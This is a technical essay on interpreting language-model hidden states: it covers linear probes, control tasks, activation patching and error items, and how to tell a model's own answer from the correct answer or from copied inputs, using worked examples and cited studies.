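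The test set needs mistakes both on questions that require written steps and on questions that don't. Suppose the model errs only on questions that require written steps, and a probe at the end of the prompt succeeds on the other questions but fails on these. The probe may be reading the model's own answer, which the model settles early only on the easier questions, or the correct answer, which the model also computes early only on the easier questions. Mistakes on the easier questions, such as Sydney, distinguish these explanations. Mistakes on the harder questions do the same later in the response, when the model has worked out an answer.

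The two groups should also have similar error rates, so that the questions that need reasoning aren't simply the harder ones. Questions on which reasoning changes the model's answer are worth keeping too. The model might answer 300 to the apple question at once but 180 after reasoning. If a probe trained on final answers predicts 300 from the end of the prompt, it has probably found the answer the model would have given without reasoning.

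## What do a successful and a failed probe show?

Suppose the correct answer to the apple question is 180, but a model is about to answer 300, and a probe on the hidden state just before the answer also gives 300. The probe's output differs from the correct answer, but its success still has four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What the state contains | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model computed 300 and uses it | 300 | Replacing the 300 in the state doesn't change the answer |
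| The model computed 300 but doesn't use it here | 300 | Replacing the 300 does change the answer |
| The probe does the addition | 240 and 60 | A probe that gets only the two numbers does much worse |
| The probe detects something that tends to accompany 300 | A cue, such as wording that makes the model add | The probe still works when the cue and the answer vary separately |

The model computes its next token directly from the last layer's state, so it uses whatever that state encodes about that token. At earlier layers and tokens, any of the four explanations could be true.

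Correlated cues are hard to exclude because there are so many. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained correctness probes on the hidden states of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters working on hard maths problems. The probes had an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using only eleven features of the written text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided in advance that a probe would need to beat the text classifier by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, and these probes fell short.

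They also found that two probes on the same states could rank two kinds of failed attempt in opposite orders. In one kind, a single step had made a correct answer almost unreachable. In the other, the model could still have recovered. In the larger model, the correctness probe scored the unrecoverable attempt higher in 76% of pairs. Another probe, trained partly on how often the model recovered when it restarted from a given step, scored it higher in only 40%. The probes differed in several ways besides their training labels, so the labels may not explain the reversal. But a score can clearly depend on how researchers train the probe as well as on the state.

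### What control tasks rule out

Researchers often use control tasks to check whether a probe has learned the task itself rather than reading the information from the hidden state. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced them for probes that predict a word's part of speech. Such a probe could succeed without finding any grammar in the hidden state. For example, it could recognise the word "walk" and memorise that it is a verb (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025).

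To measure this ability, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word occurred. "Walk" might count as an adjective in every sentence. The language model had no reason to encode these arbitrary labels, so a probe could learn them only by recognising words and memorising a table. They then defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

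A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on the real task.

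A researcher could run a similar control for the sums in Gemma 2 2B. When two three-digit numbers add up to less than 1,000, their hundreds digits form one of 36 ordered pairs. The researcher could assign a random digit to each pair, such as 2 for the pair 3 and 4, and train the probe on those labels. A high score would show that the probe can learn a table from the inputs, so it might also have learned the sums that way. The labels have to recur across questions, because no probe could score above chance on new questions if every question had its own random label.

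Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as a sign that the state genuinely encodes the property. That goes too far for arithmetic, because a simple rule is easier to learn than a random table. Suppose the state contains the digits $a$ and $b$ as quantities. A linear probe could give each possible total $c$ the score

$$2c(a+b) - c^2,$$

which is highest when $c = a+b$. This probe would do the addition itself and still fail the control task, so its selectivity would be high. Control tasks also provide no evidence about whether the model uses a value, or whether the probe has found a correlated cue such as the question's difficulty.

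Researchers disagree even about what the control score measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are quite unlike real language, because the best model for a control task only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe based on prompts scored 74.5% on the control, although other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. A state that makes words easy to recognise also makes random labels easier to learn.

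### A digit that is present but hard to read

A failed probe is even harder to interpret than a successful one. Merin found that ordinary probes often fail to read a digit that is certainly present in the state. The ten prompts in each of his sets differ only in one digit of the question, so any difference between their states at the last prompt token must come from that digit.

A linear probe could read the digit on kinds of question it had not seen in training once the average state of each set was subtracted. Its accuracy averaged 0.79 to 0.88 in three of the four models tested and was higher in the fourth, while an ordinary probe never exceeded 0.27.

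Merin then tried to close the gap with more data. With about 45,000 training questions, the best ordinary probe read the digit with an accuracy of 0.52 in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B and at most 0.29 in the other layers he tested. On the same test questions, a probe reached 0.86 after he subtracted the average. Someone who tried only the ordinary probe would have concluded that the digit was mostly gone by those layers.

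The digit is hard to read because it changes the hidden state very little, while differences between questions change it a lot along the same directions. In Ouro-1.4B, the states for the ten versions of a question varied only 5% to 7% as much as the states for different questions. Replacing the digit with a random word changed the state more, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B an ordinary probe identified the word with an accuracy of 0.24 to 0.74. Subtracting the average state across a question's versions removes the variation between questions, but this method can't read the digit from a single new prompt because it needs other versions of the same question.

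We don't know how far this applies to answers. The digit was copied from the question, and Merin did not test whether values that a language model computes are equally hard to read. In small transformers trained on a single type of problem, there was no such gap for a computed value. Even so, an ordinary probe's failure on varied questions is weak evidence that an answer is absent.

Merin's result also makes a successful probe harder to interpret. Even irrelevant words left traces at the last prompt token, so when a probe finds a sum there, the state probably also contains the numbers being added.

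### Telling a computed value from its inputs

Merin developed a series of tests for whether a state encodes a value the model has computed. In one of his problems, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more, and uses 13. The answer is $a+b-c = 47$, and the model never writes the intermediate sum, 60. To find out whether the state encodes $a+b$, he varied the numbers and kept the rest of the problem fixed.

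The first test is whether the state contains more than separate copies of $a$ and $b$. Merin trained a linear probe on the digits themselves, each coded as a list of zeros with a single 1. Any state that contains only separate copies can be written as $f(a) + g(b)$, and a linear probe on such a state can do no better than the probe on the digits. Merin calls the digit probe's accuracy the copy ceiling. If a probe on the state scores above it, the model has combined the two numbers in some way.

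However, a model can combine numbers without computing the sum that the problem needs. A network may mix its inputs so thoroughly that a probe can read $a+b$ and $a-b$ equally well. Merin's next test, the operation swap, therefore uses pairs of problems that differ in one phrase. A friend "gave her" more stickers in one version and "took" some in the other. If the state encodes the intermediate value, a probe should read $a+b$ better than $a-b$ in the first version and worse in the second.

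Let $D_+$ be the lead of $a+b$ over $a-b$ on the addition problems, and $D_-$ the lead of $a-b$ over $a+b$ on the subtraction problems. Each lead is a difference in how much of the variation between states the two values explain, once the effects of the copied numbers have been removed. The test statistic is the average of the two leads,

$$I = \frac{D_+ + D_-}{2}.$$

If the model simply encoded differences more strongly than sums, $D_-$ would rise and $D_+$ would fall by the same amount, so $I$ would not change. The test also requires both leads to be positive.

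To decide how large $I$ must be, Merin generated 420 artificial sets of states that contained copies of the inputs and random mixtures of them, but no computed value. In these sets, $I$ was never more than 19% of $N$, the share of variation explained by the value the problem needs. He set the threshold at 30% of $N$. None of another 420 artificial sets passed it, but real models may mix their inputs in ways the simulations did not cover.

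### Patching without the copy

The remaining question is whether the model uses the value. Merin tested this by patching. He took a second problem with a different intermediate value and replaced the part of the first problem's state that encodes this value:

$$h \leftarrow h + UU^\top(h' - h).$$

Here $h'$ is the state from the second problem, and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions encoding the value. If the model uses the value, its output should change to the one the new value implies.

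The directions that encode a sum usually overlap with those that encode the copied numbers, so a patch could change the output by changing an input. In most of his tests, Merin removed the copied number's directions from $U$ before patching. He also patched random directions for comparison, and required the real patch to change a share of outputs at least 10 percentage points higher.

### Testing the tests

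A method that never finds a computed value would produce a lot of negative results, so Merin also tried his patches on cases where he knew the answer. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. Patching random directions had no effect in any of these cases.

| Value and position | Outputs that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| A sub-answer, one token before the model writes it | 61% |
| A sub-answer already written and needed four tokens later | 81% |
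| An unwritten country, at the name of a city in it | 79% |
| The same country, at the last prompt token | 0% |

The last two rows come from prompts that ask for the capital of the country where a given city is located. The model has to identify the country but never writes it. From layer 12 on, a simple classifier could read the country at the last prompt token with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00. But replacing even the whole state at that token had no effect until after layer 20, when the model had already worked out the capital, so the country was clearly readable at that position but not used there.

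The first version of the operation swap failed its own check because it did not show that the state followed the operation one token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote a sub-answer. This version compared the accuracy of probes for the two values instead of the share of variation the probes explained. Merin traced the problem to the probes, which could read even random functions of the two numbers with an accuracy of at least 0.99. With every score near the maximum, accuracy couldn't show which function the state encoded most strongly.

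He then switched to shares of variation, and the revised test passed on new problems in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B. But in small transformers, it gave a positive result wherever the value was readable, even at positions where the model didn't use it. It also gave unclear results just three tokens before a pretrained model wrote the value. A positive result therefore indicates that a value is present, but a negative or unclear one doesn't show that it is absent.

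On the sticker problems, Ouro-1.4B passed the revised operation swap just before the last digit of the answer. The intermediate sum explained only 0.6% of the remaining variation on addition problems, and patching it changed 4% of the answers, compared with 0.3% for random directions. Since the answer is $a+b-c$, a state that contains the answer and a copy of $c$ also determines $a+b$. No probe can distinguish a sum that the model computed on the way to the answer from one that merely follows from the answer and $c$.

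### Does a model compute sub-answers before it writes them?

Merin applied the same tests to a published claim about chain of thought. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave nine models small systems of equations, such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". The models wrote out each step, finding the sub-answer B before A. The researchers trained a linear probe for every token, layer and variable, and counted a value as computed once a probe reached 90% accuracy.

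In Qwen2.5-7B, probes on the states before the written steps decoded B with at most 50.5% accuracy and A with 17.9%. Once the model was writing its steps, probes decoded both almost perfectly. Patching showed that the final answer depended heavily on the written steps and very little on the states from the question. Kudo and colleagues concluded that the models compute their answers as they write.

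The probes learned the correct values, but the models solved nearly every problem, so those values were almost always the models' own answers too. When Llama 3.2 3B did get a problem wrong, the correct sub-answer had often been readable at an earlier step.

The 90% threshold is unreliable. When Merin repeated the experiment, the same kind of probe read one of the numbers copied from the question with only 59% accuracy at the last prompt token, although minimal pairs showed that the number was encoded there. The threshold would classify that number as missing, so a reading of 50.5% doesn't establish that the sub-answer is missing either.

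Patching can mislead in the opposite direction. Merin used a shorter format in which the model wrote only the values of B and A, and replaced states at the last number in B's equation. Here is how often the model then wrote the other problem's sub-answer:

| What was replaced | Sub-answer changed |
|---|---|
| The whole state | 96% |
| Only the directions of the copied number | 96% |
| The directions of the sub-answer | 30% |
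| The directions of the sub-answer, without the copy | 2% |

The patch was mainly changing an input, since nearly all of the 30% effect disappears when the copy is removed. The effect is therefore weak evidence that the model had already computed B when it read the equation.

Merin also had the model answer without writing any steps. An ordinary probe at the last prompt token could read the sub-answer with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. Yet replacing the whole state at that token almost never changed the answer. The probe had found information about the sub-answer at a position that the answer didn't depend on.

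The model could still have carried the sub-answer forward through several positions at once, in which case patching one of them would not be enough. Merin tested this with pairs of problems that have the same answer but different sub-answers, such as 1 + 5 and 2 + 4. Replacing the sub-answer 5 in the first problem with 4 should change the model's answer from 6 to 5. He replaced the states at all five tokens between B's equation and the token just before the answer, in every layer. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of the answers changed as predicted. When he instead replaced the states at one of the numbers in B's equation, 88% to 90% did.

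A test with these pairs can't detect a finished answer, because both problems in a pair have the same answer. When Merin repeated the test with pairs that had different answers, the model gave the other problem's answer in 8% of cases. Most of the effect came from the equals sign just before the answer. The states there may contain an early version of the answer, or copies of the inputs that the model combines later.

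These results fit Kudo and colleagues' conclusion that the models don't compute the sub-answer as they read the question. But when the model wrote out its steps, Merin couldn't determine from his tests whether it had computed B beforehand. He also re-examined only one of the nine models. The last two tests used only problems that the model answered correctly, so they don't show what its states contain before a mistake.

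### A readable rhyme that most models don't use

Rhyming verse provides another test. If the first line ends in "fright", a model might end the second with "night". *Where's the Plan?* tested whether a linear probe could predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models tested, the probe predicted the word much better from the line break than from the first word after it.

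The researchers then took pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different rhymes and replaced the states in one with those from the other. The table shows how often the second line switched to the new rhyme when they replaced the states at one position in every layer.

| Model | Replaced at the last word of the line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
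| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The line break had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B. None of the eleven other models tested, including smaller Gemma models, exceeded 7%. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference is far too large for sampling alone to explain.

The probe results could have come from a copy of the last word. A probe has a good chance of predicting "night" from a state that encodes "fright", even if the model hasn't chosen a rhyme. The effect of patching the last word isn't evidence of a plan either, because replacing its states in every layer is much like changing the word in the prompt. Gemma-3-27B did move the rhyme information to the line break, but that information may be the rhyme sound rather than a particular word.

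The experiment also shows that a negative patching result can be misleading. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the output of any single attention head at the line break had no measurable effect, but replacing five together changed the rhyme in 46% of cases. If a model has several copies of the same information, replacing one of them may change nothing.

### Steering where a probe fails

An intervention sometimes works even when a probe does barely better than chance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* recorded hidden states while a model reasoned in writing, then inserted each one into a second run that had to answer directly. It trained a linear probe to predict from each state whether the second run would answer correctly. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC averaged 0.80 across 25 tasks but was only 0.52 on Causal Judgement, a set of questions with two possible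 answers.

For each question, the researchers also computed a direction from the states that led to a correct answer and those that did not. They then rotated the last state of the direct prompt to point along this direction. The rotation raised accuracy on Causal Judgement from 56% to 86%, compared with 55% for written reasoning.

The experiment shows that some change to the state makes the model answer correctly, but it doesn't show that the original state encoded the correct answer and the probe missed it. The researchers used the answer key to sort the states, so they chose each direction because it led to the correct answer. When they averaged the directions over a task, the rotation no longer helped.

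The way the states are labeled may also partly explain the probe's failure. A state that clearly encodes "yes" gets a positive label on questions where "yes" is correct and a negative one where "no" is correct. If the two kinds of question are equally common, a linear probe can't predict the label from "yes" alone, although a probe for the model's own answer might detect the "yes" perfectly. The labeling can't be the whole explanation, because the probes did much better on some other tasks with two possible answers.

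### Can a state be wrong along with the model?

Suppose that a state encodes 300, and that replacing it changes the model's answer to the apple question. This may not be enough to show that the state represents that answer, because many philosophers hold that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. A fuel gauge, for example, can misrepresent the fuel level by pointing to "full" when the tank is empty.

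Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) applies this idea to language models. Harding argues that part of a model represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for something like a belief. The accuracy criterion is compatible with Harding's last condition because a representation that is usually accurate can still sometimes be wrong.

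On this view, items the model gets wrong show whether a state represents the model's own answer, as well as which label a probe has learned. If a state represents how many apples the model takes to be good, it should encode 300 when the model wrongly answers 300. A state that encodes 180 when the model answers 300 may represent the correct answer, but it doesn't represent the model's answer.

One objection is that we can usually redescribe a mistake as a correct representation of something else. The philosopher Jerry Fodor discussed a version of this as the disjunction problem. For example, a state that encodes 300 is wrong about the number of good apples, but it is right about the sum of 240 and 60 and about what the model will write next. To call it a mistake, we need an independent reason to think the state is about the good apples. What training rewarded might provide one, but it may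 not determine precisely enough what the state is about.

Others doubt that there is a further question about what a hidden state really represents. Daniel Dennett argued that it is right to attribute beliefs to a system when doing so reliably predicts its behaviour, and someone who takes this view could accept all the probe and patching results without asking that question. On either view, the evidence has to include cases where the model is wrong.

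### What each combination of results shows

Patching should therefore also include error items. A researcher could take a state from a run in which the model answers 300 and insert it into a run on another apple question, which the model normally gets right. If the second run then answers 300, the patch has transferred the first run's wrong answer, and if it answers 180, the patch has transferred the correct one. The patch must leave out the copies of 240 and 60, because the second run could otherwise add them itself.

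The table applies to an own-answer probe that has passed the checks for copied inputs and correlated cues. "Patching" means replacing the part of the state that the probe reads, or the whole state if the probe fails.

| Items the model gets right | Error items | Does patching change the answer as predicted? | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe succeeds | Probe gives the model's answer | Yes, including on error items | The state encodes the model's own answer, and the output depends on it |
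| Probe succeeds | Probe gives the model's answer | No | The model's own answer is readable here, but there is no evidence that the model uses it at this position |
| Probe succeeds | Probe gives the correct answer | Yes | The state encodes information about the correct answer that can affect the output |
| Probe succeeds | Probe gives the correct answer | No | The correct answer is readable, but there is no evidence that the model uses it here |
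| Probe succeeds | Probe gives neither | Yes, on items the model gets right | The model uses the information when it is right, and may encode wrong answers differently |
| Probe succeeds | Probe gives neither | No | The state predicts right answers, but it may not encode the model's own answer |
| Probe fails | Probe fails | Yes | The output depends on the state, possibly through copied inputs, in a way that this probe can't read |
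| Probe fails | Probe fails | No | There is no evidence that the state encodes the model's answer, but the answer could still be there |
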